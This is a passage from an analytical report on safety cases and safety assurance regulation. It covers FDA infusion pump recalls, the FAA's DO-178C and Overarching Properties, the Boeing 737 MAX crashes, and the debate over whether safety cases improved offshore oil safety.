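The FDA's stated aim was to reduce recalls and adverse events. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) examined 70 serious (Class I) recalls from 2001 to 2017 and found that they peaked in 2013, then gradually declined. An important source of risk was that pumps delivered the wrong amount of fluid.

The decline did not last. *FDA Infusion Pump Recalls* (Chen, 2026) used FDA databases to count 11 Class I recalls in 2014, 27 in 2020, 17 in 2024 and 27 in 2025. Those totals include implanted pumps, which the guidance does not cover. The FDA's *TPLC* database lists 90 recalls of general-purpose pumps between February 2021 and March 2026. Of these, 46 were Class I, including a few from repair firms. Of the 87 recalls from 2005 to 2009, 14 were Class I.

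These figures are disappointing, but they do not show that safety cases failed, mainly because none of them separates pumps that had a safety case from pumps that did not. They are also not adjusted for the number of pumps in hospital use, and the FDA may have begun to classify recalls as Class I more readily. Counting methods differ widely too. For 2020, Chen counts 27 Class I recalls of infusion pumps, while *Sustained Reduction in Intravenous Pump Turnaround Time Using Lean Methodology*, a hospital study, mentions 10 pump recalls among 32 for all medical devices.

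Adverse event reports are even harder to interpret. The FDA received about 888,000 reports for general-purpose pumps in 2022 and 53,000 in 2025. About half of the reports since 2021 mention a crack, and about half record no symptoms in the patient. The totals probably reflect how companies report damage more than how often pumps hurt people.

Chen examined 1,180 recall notices of every class and found that software and alarms were the most common themes. Both had been prominent among the FDA's concerns in 2010. In one Class I recall from 2025, Baxter Spectrum pumps of one version had received software meant for another version, which could cause an incorrect flow rate. In another, Zyno Medical had released software without validating it, which affected the alarm volume and the detection of air in the tube.

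The FDA's 2014 hazard lists already included installing the wrong software version, which can happen after the design is finished. The FDA recommends that manufacturers keep the safety case up to date throughout a pump's life, but they normally submit it only with a new 510(k). If a company's control over its software releases deteriorates between submissions, reviewers may not find out until something goes wrong.

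Even the record of a pump that went on sale after 2014 may not show whether the guidance works. MedTech Dive reported a recall of more than 52,000 Nimbus pumps, distributed between 2015 and 2024, after nearly 3,700 complaints, including reports of six serious injuries and one death. Users had reported battery failures, blockages and leaks, all of which are on the FDA's lists. But the FDA might have cleared the design before the final guidance, and the manufacturer was free to use another approach. A researcher could learn more from the public summaries of cleared pumps. Baxter states in its summary that it prepared a safety assurance case, so it should be possible to identify at least some of the pumps that had one and compare their recall rates with those of the rest.

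### The position in 2026

The FDA confirmed in 2017 that its 2014 guidance represented the agency's current thinking, and in September 2026 its website still listed the document as final.

In June 2023, the FDA issued a separate guidance on device software that changed how much software documentation it expects. Infusion pumps were of "Major" concern under the 2005 guidance that this replaced. They now generally need "Enhanced" documentation, though this can vary with the device. The FDA added a note about the change to the front of the pump guidance and kept the recommendation of a safety case.

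Manufacturers can also use an industry guide, *Medical device safety assurance case guidance* (2019), usually called TIR38. It is published by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body. FDA staff helped to develop argument structures for AAMI's work on safety cases. An earlier edition, AAMI (2015), included chapters on confidence cases, common mistakes and writing a case for an existing device. The 2019 edition, still the latest in June 2026, contains a detailed hypothetical example and places the safety case within the risk management file that manufacturers keep under the international standard ISO 14971.

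In July 2019 the FDA added TIR38 to its list of recognised standards, making it the first standard on safety assurance cases to be included, as Mulero (2019) reported in *FDA Recognizes Standards for Medical Device Interoperability, Safety Assurance Cases*. AAMI supports the method on the grounds that reviewers often face thousands of pages of design documents without any summary of why the designers think the product is safe. This problem applies to ventilators as much as to infusion pumps, and TIR38 covers medical devices in general.

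The FDA has not recommended assurance cases for medical devices in general. In January 2011 it announced that it would evaluate them as part of a plan to strengthen the whole 510(k) programme, and it chose pumps for the first test. Fifteen years later, it still has a dedicated recommendation only for pumps. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, a list of the device guidance the agency hoped to issue or was working on, includes no title about safety assurance cases for other devices.

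The same list includes guidance on AI-enabled device software, which the FDA had yet to finalise. The guidance's title mentions managing such software over its life and what manufacturers should submit, but not a safety assurance case. If a manufacturer put AI into an ordinary class II infusion pump, the FDA would still recommend a safety case, because it recommends one for these pumps with or without AI.

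## The FAA and aircraft software

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves most aircraft software without a safety case. Manufacturers usually follow DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE wrote together. The first version appeared in 1982. The current one appeared in 2011, and the FAA recognised it in 2013. FAA guidance describes DO-178C as one acceptable method, so a manufacturer may propose another.

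### Levels, objectives and evidence

Engineers first carry out a separate system safety assessment of what would happen to the aircraft if each function failed. They then assign the software a level based on the worst effect it could have if it misbehaved. DO-178C sets no failure rate, because testing cannot show that software fails less than once in a billion hours. Instead, it specifies more checks for software that could cause more harm.

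| Level | Worst effect of misbehaving software | Number of objectives | How far tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition must affect a decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision must go both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement must run |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No requirement |

Suppose an aircraft should allow reverse thrust only if its left and right wheels are both on the ground, but a programmer has written "or" instead of "and". The code gives the right answer in one test with all the wheels down and another with all the wheels up. These two tests run the code and produce both outcomes of the decision, so they could satisfy the coverage objectives for Levels C and B. Level A also requires tests with only one set of wheels down, which reveal the mistake.

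The manufacturer agrees on a plan with the FAA, carries it out, and submits evidence that it has met the objectives. The evidence includes requirements, test cases, results, and records that link each requirement to the code and the tests. At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to do more of the checking. DO-178C suggests activities for meeting the objectives, but a manufacturer may choose different ones if the FAA agrees.

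### The missing reasons

DO-178C rarely explains why meeting its objectives makes software safe enough. At Level D, for instance, the manufacturer must show that the software's high-level requirements comply with the wider system's requirements, can be traced to them, and are accurate and consistent. At Level C, it must also show that the high-level requirements are verifiable and follow the company's standards, and that the algorithms are accurate. DO-178C does not explain why the first three checks are enough for Level D, or why Level C needs the others.

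In 2012 the FAA asked NASA to reconstruct the missing argument. The results are in a report by the two NASA researchers who also examined methods for quantifying confidence. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, followed the wording of DO-178C as closely as possible, guessed at its reasons as little as possible, and put off judging the argument until they had written it all down. An earlier attempt by the MITRE Corporation had simply turned the chapters of the previous version into claims, such as that the developer had taken "system aspects" into account. Holloway and Graydon looked for the reasoning underneath. Their argument for Level D, simplified, is:

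- Claim: The software does what it is meant to do and is safe enough for Level D.
  - Assumption: a separate safety process has given the software team valid and sufficient requirements.
  - Argument step: software that correctly implements those requirements is safe.
  - Subclaim: The high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements.
    - Evidence: results of checks for compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability.
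  - Subclaim: The finished code properly refines the high-level requirements.
    - Evidence: test cases, results and trace records, which show among other things that the code copes with abnormal inputs and works on the aircraft's own computer.
  - Confidence argument: the developer planned the work adequately, checked its own verification, controlled versions of every document, had quality assurance in place and kept the FAA informed.

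The argument depends mostly on the assumption near the top. Correct software is safe only if its requirements include everything needed for safety, because software may correctly implement a dangerous requirement. DO-178C leaves that to the separate safety process, which also sets the software's level. If that process wrongly assigns Level D to software that could destroy the aircraft, the developer does far less checking and is more likely to miss a critical error. Holloway and Graydon found that some critics of DO-178C seemed unaware of how much it depends on the safety process. They also doubted that the standard and the safety process could stay separate as software takes over more of an aircraft's functions.

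They found a less obvious assumption about the documents that serve as evidence. Under DO-178C, these should be unambiguous, complete, verifiable, consistent, modifiable and traceable, but no objective directly requires anyone to show that the requirements are complete or modifiable. Some reviewers may ask for this anyway, which could help explain why companies report such different amounts of work to gain approval. Requirements must also be "accurate", a word the standard does not define.

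At most steps, Holloway and Graydon found no stated reason why the evidence was sufficient, so they wrote only that meeting the objectives was enough. This was partly because they had a rule against guessing, and the people who wrote the objectives may have had good reasons that they didn't state. But when the committee behind DO-178C tried to write a full rationale, its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary and disagreed about why. They disagreed even more about which levels each objective should apply to.

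People can agree on a precaution for different reasons, so this does not make the objectives arbitrary. It becomes a problem when a company wants to replace one kind of evidence with another, such as a test with a mathematical proof. The company has to show that the proof serves the same purpose, which is difficult if nobody has said what the test was for.

### Three properties instead of 71 objectives

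In December 2015 the FAA invited specialists from industry and government to a workshop on reducing the existing objectives for software, hardware and whole systems to a small set. They and their successors arrived at three Overarching Properties, which a NASA paper set out in 2019:

- Intent: the written record of what the system should do is correct and complete, compared with what its stakeholders need. These needs include any that come from the safety assessment or from regulations.
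- Correctness: the system does what the record specifies, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: no part of the system that goes beyond the record has an unacceptable impact, meaning one that compromises the safety assessment.

The invented infusion pump whose designers forgot to limit the patient's button would lack Intent. If its software delivered the drug at the wrong rate, it would lack Correctness. The pump would lack Innocuity if engineers had left in a test mode that emptied the bag into the patient and a nurse could start that mode by accident.

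The working group spent much of 2017 and 2018 on criteria for deciding whether a system has the properties. Case studies exposed weaknesses in that approach, so the group published the properties without criteria, and each applicant has to argue that its system has the properties. Wasson and Holloway (2022), in *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*, explain how to write and assess these arguments. Each argument states a conclusion, the premises, the reasoning that connects them and the meanings of the important terms. Their examples use structured text instead of diagrams. Wasson and Holloway regard the properties as the goals that any method of assurance should reach, and do not intend them to replace DO-178C.

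Daw and Holloway replied to five misconceptions about the properties in *From Skepticism to Understanding* (2025). Two of their replies are that the properties express old principles in a new way and that they apply outside aviation with little change. They also insist that the properties do not suit a checklist approach. Under DO-178C, the applicant and the regulator start from agreed objectives and negotiate how to meet them. With a new technology, the applicant must also propose and justify the objectives, and the regulator needs people who can judge the justification.

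Daw and Holloway list 14 case studies, covering conventional software, programming tools and AI, to answer the charge that the properties are too abstract to use. In one, a team studied a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery. The team established Innocuity but could not fully show Intent or Correctness, because the data might not have been representative. This result counts in the method's favour because it shows that the method does not approve everything.

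### The Raytheon and Pratt & Whitney case study

*Overarching Properties as means of compliance*, by Daw, Beecher and colleagues, gives the most detailed industrial example. The team, engineers at Raytheon Technologies and Pratt & Whitney working with NASA, considered a drone that uses an on-board model of its own movement to avoid collisions. Under DO-178C, the team would have to write and test detailed requirements for the model's internal calculations. But the intermediate values have no particular bearing on safety, as long as the results are accurate enough to steer by. The team therefore proposed using an argument from the Overarching Properties for the model and DO-178C for the rest of the software.

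For Intent, they used as the standard a second model that is more accurate than the on-board one but too slow to run in flight. They argued that this second model represents the drone well, that the on-board model must match it as closely as the controls require, and that the requirements cover abnormal inputs, numerical instability, memory and timing. For Correctness, they planned to test the on-board model over the full range of conditions in which the drone can safely fly. If a result fell outside a cautious margin, they would have to show that the drone would still fly safely.

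For Innocuity, they assumed that the model had no unwanted behaviour, listed the reasons this might be false, and turned each reason into a premise to support. The premises cover problems that the team knows about but has not fixed, and side effects of the way the programmers wrote the model. Another premise is that testing will uncover any other unexpected behaviour. This is probably the weakest premise, because it requires the tests to find everything, and they cover only a sample of the situations the drone will meet.

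Under the proposed process, the company would submit its argument with its software plan. The FAA would reply with rebuttals until the two sides agreed, and would review the argument again once it was complete. If the company's reasoning was unacceptable, it would find out before it had paid for all the evidence.

The study focused on how to write such arguments, and much less on whether reviewers can judge them well. An argumentation specialist and an experienced certification specialist did most of the writing, and Daw and colleagues expect other companies to need a similar team at first. Engineers were used to listing activities and had to learn to write statements that could be true or false. There was a concern that regulators could be overwhelmed if every applicant brought a different argument, so the study team suggested using the properties only where existing standards work badly,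 and building a library of approved patterns.

### No known approval

There appears to be no public record of an FAA approval based on the Overarching Properties. None of the 14 case studies that Daw and Holloway describe mentions one. The project timeline in Holloway's 2022 talk, *The Overarching Properties & Overarching Properties Related Arguments Part 1*, gives only "2022-2?" as the date of actual use. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) still described the FAA and NASA as considering the properties as a basis for an alternative to existing standards.

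The nearest thing to an approval may be QGen, a tool that turns engineers' diagrams into code. Daw and colleagues report that Collins Aerospace and the software company AdaCore were using the properties in a project to qualify it at the highest level, with FAA oversight. The qualification was still under way in July 2021, according to a press release on Business Wire. If it succeeded, it would cover a tool for writing aircraft software, not a system that flies. The FAA settles questions about many unusual methods in papers it shares only with the applicant, so an approval could exist without outsiders knowing.

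### Where the FAA does accept safety arguments

The FAA already relies on explicit arguments for some operations. Under its rules for small drones, an operator can apply for a waiver from a standard limit, for instance to fly beyond the pilot's sight. The application must describe the operation and justify the claim that it can be done safely. This is a small safety case, although the FAA prescribes no notation for it. In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight, under which operators would hold permits or certificates and manufacturers would declare that their drones met accepted standards. Britain had likewise moved away from free-form safety cases for drones that April.

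The FAA also runs American air traffic control and has to justify changes to it. Before introducing a procedure or piece of equipment that could affect safety, its staff identify the hazards, estimate the risks, choose controls and plan how to monitor the results. Managers sign the resulting document to accept the risk, and a separate oversight office within the FAA must approve the controls for high-risk hazards. The document serves much of the same purpose as a safety case, but it is organised as an assessment of hazards rather than a chain of claims.

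The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) acknowledges that existing software guidance is inadequate for systems that learn from data. DO-178C depends on tracing each requirement to the code, but nobody can trace a requirement to particular numbers among the thousands in a neural network. The FAA intends to gain experience on low-risk uses first and to agree methods with individual companies, because it does not think one kind of evidence will suit every use. It also distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service, which it regards as a research problem. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ended in 2024, still found uncertainty about how to certify either the technology or its uses with confidence.

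For the FAA, Paul and colleagues at GE tried the Overarching Properties on a hypothetical Level A system that uses cameras and neural networks to line an aircraft up with the centre of the runway after touchdown. Innocuity was the hardest property to argue for, because it concerns parts of the system that no requirement calls for, and a neural network has no such identifiable parts. The team argued instead that engineers would identify every way the network could fail and deal with each one, either in the component itself or further along in the system. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure if its three inputs disagree for ten cycles in a row.

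That argument works only if the list of failures is complete, which Paul and colleagues concede is hard to prove. The safeguard in the example can also miss a fault shared by all three inputs, because if they are all wrong in the same way, they still agree and the system announces nothing.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights, a sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high, and a software function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The software did what its requirements specified, so checking the code more carefully against those requirements would not have prevented the crashes.

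Boeing's safety assessment had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it in time. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption by making MCAS activate in a simulator. But Boeing had not simulated the false sensor reading that triggered MCAS in the crashes, which would also have set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The simulator pilots therefore had a much simpler problem than the crews of the aircraft that crashed.

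An explicit argument might well have exposed this. It would have needed a claim such as "Pilots will counter an unwanted activation in time", with the simulator tests as evidence. A reviewer looking for defeaters would naturally have asked whether the tests resembled a real failure. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. If the claim about pilots had been tied to the smaller figure, the increase should have prompted a new review of it. Safety cases are good at putting the reasoning in one place, whereas an international panel of aviation authorities found that the documents Boeing gave the FAA never presented MCAS as a complete, integrated function, and that the FAA did not know enough about it to assess it independently.

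This may well not have been enough. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond quickly, so Boeing could have cited it as justification, and a reviewer used to seeing it might have accepted it without further question. A House of Representatives committee later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, when the usual assumption was four, and had judged the result catastrophic. According to the committee, Boeing did not tell the FAA. It could have left the same result out of a safety case, as BAE Systems concealed how many of the Nimrod's hazards were still open. Leveson's objection that people who argue for safety tend to look for supporting evidence also applies here.

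Stating a risk openly does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. After the first crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the design. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, relying on a directive that reminded pilots what to do.

An argument from the Overarching Properties could also have missed the problem if it covered only the software. Intent includes the needs that the safety assessment identifies, but the properties leave that assessment to someone else. The software team could have accepted the "major" classification and the assumption about pilots without question, as it could under DO-178C. The argument would have had to cover the whole aircraft, including the crew, to expose the mistake.

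Defenders of DO-178C can reply that the standard worked as intended on the 737 MAX, and that its wider record is strong. In decades of flying, investigators have not blamed any well-known fatal airliner accident on certified flight software failing to meet its requirements. There have been close calls, such as in 2005, when a software fault on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 let the aircraft use readings from a sensor that had already failed, and it pitched up sharply before the crew regained control. DO-178C is also not the only reason for aviation's safety, which the FAA attributes to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and the management of risks in service.

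This record is a good reason to keep DO-178C for conventional software, where a new method could easily do worse. But the record mostly shows that the code matches its requirements. In 2008, more than 100 people were injured when a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down because its flight computers had not been designed to handle a particular pattern of false sensor readings. In that case and on the 737 MAX, the mistake was made before the programming, so an explicit argument would probably help most in the system safety assessment. In December 2020, Congress told the FAA to require safety assessments that consider effects on the whole aircraft and use realistic pilot response times. Manufacturers can meet that requirement without writing a safety case, but they have to defend the assumption about pilot response times that went unchallenged on the 737 MAX.

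## Whether safety cases make systems safer

When a regulator accepts a safety case, people tend to take this as a sign that the system is safe. That inference depends on four premises:

- The case covers every hazard that matters.
- The evidence supports the claims.
- Reviewers would notice faults in the case.
- The system in use matches the one described in the case.

The premise about reviewers matters because outsiders seldom see the safety case. A patient cannot check a pump maker's hazard analysis or evidence and has to trust that somebody competent did. Most objections to safety cases are about one or two of these premises, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. For example, even an excellent reviewer cannot tell from a document that a maintenance crew has stopped following it.

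Writing a safety case might make a system safer by leading an engineer to find and correct a fault, even if later reviewers find nothing. It might also do harm by reassuring people without good reason. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe safety activities that do this, and find them in daily safety work as well as in past accidents. The Nimrod safety case was one example. The people responsible for it would have been better off knowing that nobody had finished assessing the aircraft.

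### Confirmation bias

The best-known critique is Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Leveson, an engineer at MIT, had advised the presidential commission on the 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico. Many people were then proposing safety cases for American waters, and Leveson wrote the paper to argue against them.

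The main objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. If a company asks its engineers to show that an infusion pump is safe, they will collect the tests it passed and may not look hard for another cause of over-delivery. This weakens the premises about both hazards and evidence. Leveson proposes that engineers instead look for ways the system could be unsafe.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Leveson's paper uses "safety case" only for an argument for why the system is safe, so one-sidedness is part of the definition. Eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0, two later methods, also produce safety cases, but they require the writer to look for reasons the system might be unsafe. The objection therefore applies more strongly to how safety cases are usually written than to the idea of a safety case.

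Some of the method's own developers regard the risk of confirmation bias as credible. Ibrahim Habli, Rob Alexander and Richard Hawkins, who work on safety cases at the University of York, say so in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021). They dismiss some other criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the belief that companies only ever write the case at the end of development.

BlackBerry QNX's experience suggests that the bias matters in practice. The company prepared six assurance cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, and they satisfied the outside auditors. For the 2018 case, it switched to eliminative argumentation, and its engineers found more than 20 problems that the earlier work had missed. Some were trivial, but others took so long to correct that the company had to send the certification body 13 formal requests explaining how it would fix them.

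One of these problems concerned a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automatic code check whenever they submit a change for review. In earlier years, the people preparing the case had asked whether programmers followed the rule. The programmers said yes, and a spot check supported their answer. When somebody asked whether anyone could think of a time the rule had been broken, some programmers replied that they had been worried about this for some time. They always published the results at first, but not always after a reviewer had sent the code back for changes.

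A new search using another method might have found the same problems. The company says that ordinary audits could have found each of the examples it describes. Those audits had not found them, which is also evidence against the premise that reviewers would notice faults.

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports one of the few experiments on how people write safety arguments, which tested whether the notation influences the argument's structure. Hobbs's BlackBerry QNX paper cites the experiment as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias. Such a bias would be a good reason to change how people use GSN. But Leveson's conclusion requires a comparison between engineers who write safety cases and engineers who follow a detailed standard, and nobody seems to have made it.

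### Whether reviewers would notice

Leveson (2014) summarised the critique on an engineers' mailing list, in a discussion titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. She wrote that reviewers have the same bias as authors and cannot be experts in every kind of argument an applicant might use, and that few people with the necessary skills would work for a government salary. She recalled a European regulator who said that the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand, so they accepted calculations showing that the systems would meet their targets. He could not answer when Leveson asked how they could know whether the calculations were even reasonable without understanding the designs.

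Wilkinson replies that the British and Australian offshore regimes emphasise rigorous challenge by the regulator for this reason, and that Leveson's paper says too little about the regulator's role. Wilkinson spent ten years regulating the North Sea for HSE and was the main architect of Australia's offshore regulator, so he knows how this regulatory challenge works but also has a stake in its reputation.

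The reply makes the value of a safety case depend on a good regulator, which many countries lack. According to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), another critic, Steinzor, objected in 2011 that safety cases rely on the regulatory culture around them. Leveson's figures show how much regulators differ in staffing. Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as installations, and Norway had about 100 people auditing 105 installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. Even the British department criticised after Piper Alpha had one full-time field inspector for every 27 installations.

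Leveson argues that prescriptive rules take fewer staff to enforce. She is probably right, since checking a valve against a rule takes less time than judging an argument about it. But the Gulf of Mexico had prescriptive rules before Deepwater Horizon, and they did not make up for a weak regulator either. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins observes in *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation* (2013) that many operators analyse their hazards properly only if a competent, independent and well-resourced regulator judges the result.

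Peter Ladkin, who teaches logic and works with assessors of critical systems, gave a different reply in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014). He points out that assessors in civil aviation also receive documents full of arguments and evidence, usually accompanied by a couple of the people who wrote them. Some companies submit the same material for the same equipment under both the aviation and safety-case regimes. Any psychological effect on assessors should therefore be equally strong in both.

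If Ladkin is right, confirmation bias in reviewers is no reason to prefer aviation's approach. It may still be a serious problem in both approaches, as the unchallenged assumption about pilots on the 737 MAX suggests. His argument is weaker for authors than for reviewers. DO-178C requires certain tests whatever the engineers believe, whereas someone writing a free-form safety case chooses which evidence to look for. A regulator can reduce this difference by requiring particular evidence within the case. Andrew Rae (2014) made a similar point in the same mailing-list discussion about the fear that companies will abandon good design principles. How far they do so depends on which prescriptive rules accompany the safety case and whether the regulator can spot departures from good practice.

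Ladkin recognises that some biases come from the rules themselves. The international standard IEC 61508, for example, lets developers reuse software that is "proven in use" if they have "adequate documentation", but doesn't define what is adequate. Companies are shocked when an assessor rejects their evidence, and they press assessors to accept less. Ladkin proposes spelling out what counts as enough, which would help with or without a safety case.

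### Whether the system still matches its case

A system can also come to differ from its safety case, as happened with BlackBerry QNX's code checks. The case correctly described a sound written process, but the programmers had partly stopped following it. A reviewer who read only the documents would have had no reason to object.

Systems also change when nobody intends them to. In *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp studied oil and gas leaks from British offshore installations. In one of their models, installations between 15 and 20 years old had about 76% more leaks than those under five years old, after adjusting for type, location and water depth. Installations over 20 years old were not clearly worse than new ones. A safety case that was right when the platform was new may therefore be too optimistic 15 years later.

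Regulators address this premise with inspections, reviews and performance indicators. Those tools also work under prescriptive rules, so they are not a reason to prefer either approach. The safety case can at least make inspections more useful by listing the conditions that must remain true.

### Fixed rules as the alternative

Leveson's favourite counterexample is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. In 2011 testimony, published as the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson said that before 1963 the Navy lost a submarine every two or three years on average. The sinking of the USS Thresher in April 1963, with 129 people aboard, led the Navy to set up SUBSAFE, and it has not lost a submarine certified under the programme since.

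At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost more than 20 submarines by now, so luck cannot explain the improvement. Other improvements to submarines and crew training since that earlier period might explain part of it, but few safety programmes have such a good record.

SUBSAFE may be hard for other industries to copy. Wilkinson points out that one organisation runs the whole submarine fleet and has only a few classes of boat, whereas many companies run offshore installations, and even platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment. SUBSAFE also aims only to keep water out of the submarine and help it recover if water gets in, so the Navy could list the relevant parts and set rules for each. An oil company has to deal with fires, blowouts, collisions, helicopter accidents and storms on an installation that may be the only one of its kind.

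SUBSAFE also resembles a safety case more than the comparison suggests. The Navy demands objective evidence for each requirement and has people outside the project audit that evidence. The main difference is that the Navy decides what the evidence must show, while in a safety case the writer makes that decision and defends it.

Alan Wassyng and colleagues made a related argument about software in *Software Certification: Is There a Case against Safety Cases?* (2010). They think safety cases can be useful but lack the detailed, product-specific rules that other branches of engineering have. A bridge designer, for example, calculates the load on a beam using methods the profession has agreed on, rather than inventing a new argument for how to do it, and an inspector checks whether the designer used those methods correctly.

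For opioid pumps, such a standard might say how often a patient's button may release a dose, which brands of tubing the maker must test with the clamp, how many tests to run and how many failures to allow. Makers could not then leave out the limit on the button just by forgetting it. The standard would strengthen three of the premises. The list of hazards would draw on every maker's experience, the profession would have decided in advance how much evidence is enough, and reviewers would have something definite to check.

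Like other prescriptive rules, such a standard would still cover only what its writers foresaw and might not explain why following it is enough. But the two approaches combine well. Experts can write a detailed standard for the familiar parts of a product and publish the reasons for each rule, and the maker can then write its own argument only for what is new. In Britain's scheme for drones, regulators already do something similar by writing the common argument once.

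### What offshore accident data can show

In the 2011 paper, Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases "have experienced much higher accident rates, such as offshore oil exploration and production". Wilkinson objects that the paper gives no source for this and that the published North Sea figures do not support it. The figures he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they also cannot show that the regime helped.

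Even with better figures, comparing accident rates would not show whether safety cases make systems safer, because governments tend to require them where the hazards are worst. A platform full of flammable gas in the open sea is more dangerous than most workplaces under any rules. In 2014 Leveson called it "dicey at best" to tie accident rates in different countries to their ways of regulating, because industries, technology and politics differ so much. The same caution applies to comparing oil platforms with submarines or airliners, whatever the result.

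A better comparison is between the North Sea before and after the change. Hopkins reports a rough calculation by Robin Pitblado, a risk specialist at the consultancy DNV. Two accidents caused great loss of life in eight years: the 1980 capsize of the Alexander L. Kielland, a rig in Norwegian waters, which killed 123 people, and Piper Alpha. At that rate, about six more would have followed in the next 25 years, but there were none.

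Pitblado says that these numbers are too small to rely on. If two disasters fell at random within the 33 years, the chance that both would fall in the first eight is

(8/33)² ≈ 6%.

Even this overstates the evidence, because the eight-year period begins with one disaster and ends with the other, so it was bound to contain both.

The European Commission nevertheless estimated that safety cases had halved the risk of major accidents in British waters, because rates of injury and death had fallen by half. It used this estimate to support extending safety cases across the European Union. Hopkins rejects the inference because injury rates mostly reflect ordinary hazards such as falls, and companies often have excellent injury records just before a disaster. A 2006 study for HSE compared major accidents on land before and after new British rules of 1999. It found no direct evidence that the risk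 had fallen, which was expected because such accidents are so rare.

Leaks are more informative, because they can lead to explosions and are common enough to count. British installations reported 4,294 leaks between 1992 and 2012, 192 of them major. Hopkins notes that major and "significant" leaks have each fallen by at least half since the safety case rules were introduced, and concludes that the risk of disaster has probably fallen somewhat.

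Acheampong and colleagues used a statistical regression to allow for the number, type, age, location and water depth of the installations. After this adjustment, leaks fell by about 3.2% a year between 1995 and 2011. They regard this as a sign that the safety case regime was working.

The study's own results give reason to doubt that the safety case regime reduced leaks. The leak records start in 1992, so nobody can compare the trend with the years before the regime, and the study has no comparison group of installations without safety cases. When the model includes the price of oil, the downward trend is no longer statistically significant. When the model estimates each year separately, leaks stay within about 10% of their 1995 level until 2005, then drop to about 40% below it between 2008 and 2010. (The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which suggests a problem with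 that year's data.) Later changes to the rules, inspections or equipment are at least as likely to explain the drop as a delayed effect of a regime that began in 1993.

Leaks can also rise while the regime stays the same. According to official figures reported by the campaigning magazine Hazards, leaks rose from 61 in 2008/09 to 85 in 2009/10, while the rate of major injuries almost doubled.

Comparisons between countries have similar limits. From 2007 to 2009, Norway, which has something close to a safety case regime, had lower rates of deaths, fires, collisions and losses of well control than the United States, but about twice the rate of reported injuries. Hopkins thinks this shows that Norway controls major accident risks better. That may be true, but Norway also had far more inspectors per installation, so the figures cannot show whether the lower rates were due to the safety cases or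 the inspectors.

The offshore data are consistent with a real improvement in safety and do not support Leveson's suggestion that the regime has a poor record, but they cannot show how much of the improvement came from safety cases. Hopkins thinks a convincing comparison of costs and benefits is impossible. He defends safety cases on other grounds, such as the principle that potential polluters should pay for prevention.

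### Asking people who use safety cases

Most studies have asked people whether safety cases help. For *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), HSE commissioned interviews at 21 companies chosen by independent researchers. Managers generally supported safety cases and said the cases focused attention and spending on the most important risks. Workers said they felt more confident. Managers also complained about paperwork, and drilling companies doubted that rules written after a fire on a production platform suited them.

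The interviewers tried to separate the effect of the regulations from other influences. Although the interviewees liked safety cases, only nine of the 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other 12 said the main influence was Cullen's report, and one respondent called the arrival of the regulations a "happy coincidence". But the regulations came from Cullen's report, and some companies may have acted early because they expected them.

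HSE also found "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk" in a study of the risk figures from a limited number of safety cases. The companies had calculated those figures themselves, so the finding depends on the evidence in the cases being sound, which is disputed. HSE put the cost of compliance by the end of 1995 at between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion.

In 2003 the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature on the British regime for HSE. According to the passages Wilkinson quotes, Vectra found good support for the view that safety cases improve the identification and control of hazards. Some organisations had not thought about their operations in such a structured way before preparing one. Views on safety culture were mixed, though generally positive, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. As its title indicates, the review could measure only perceived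 benefits and disadvantages. In a later UK government review, which used surveys, workshops and interviews, most respondents agreed that a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards.

These opinions deserve some weight because the people who hold them have seen the work. But safety managers and regulators have often built their careers around safety cases, and few of them can say what would have happened without one. Their opinions are better evidence that writing a safety case teaches companies about their hazards than that it prevents accidents.

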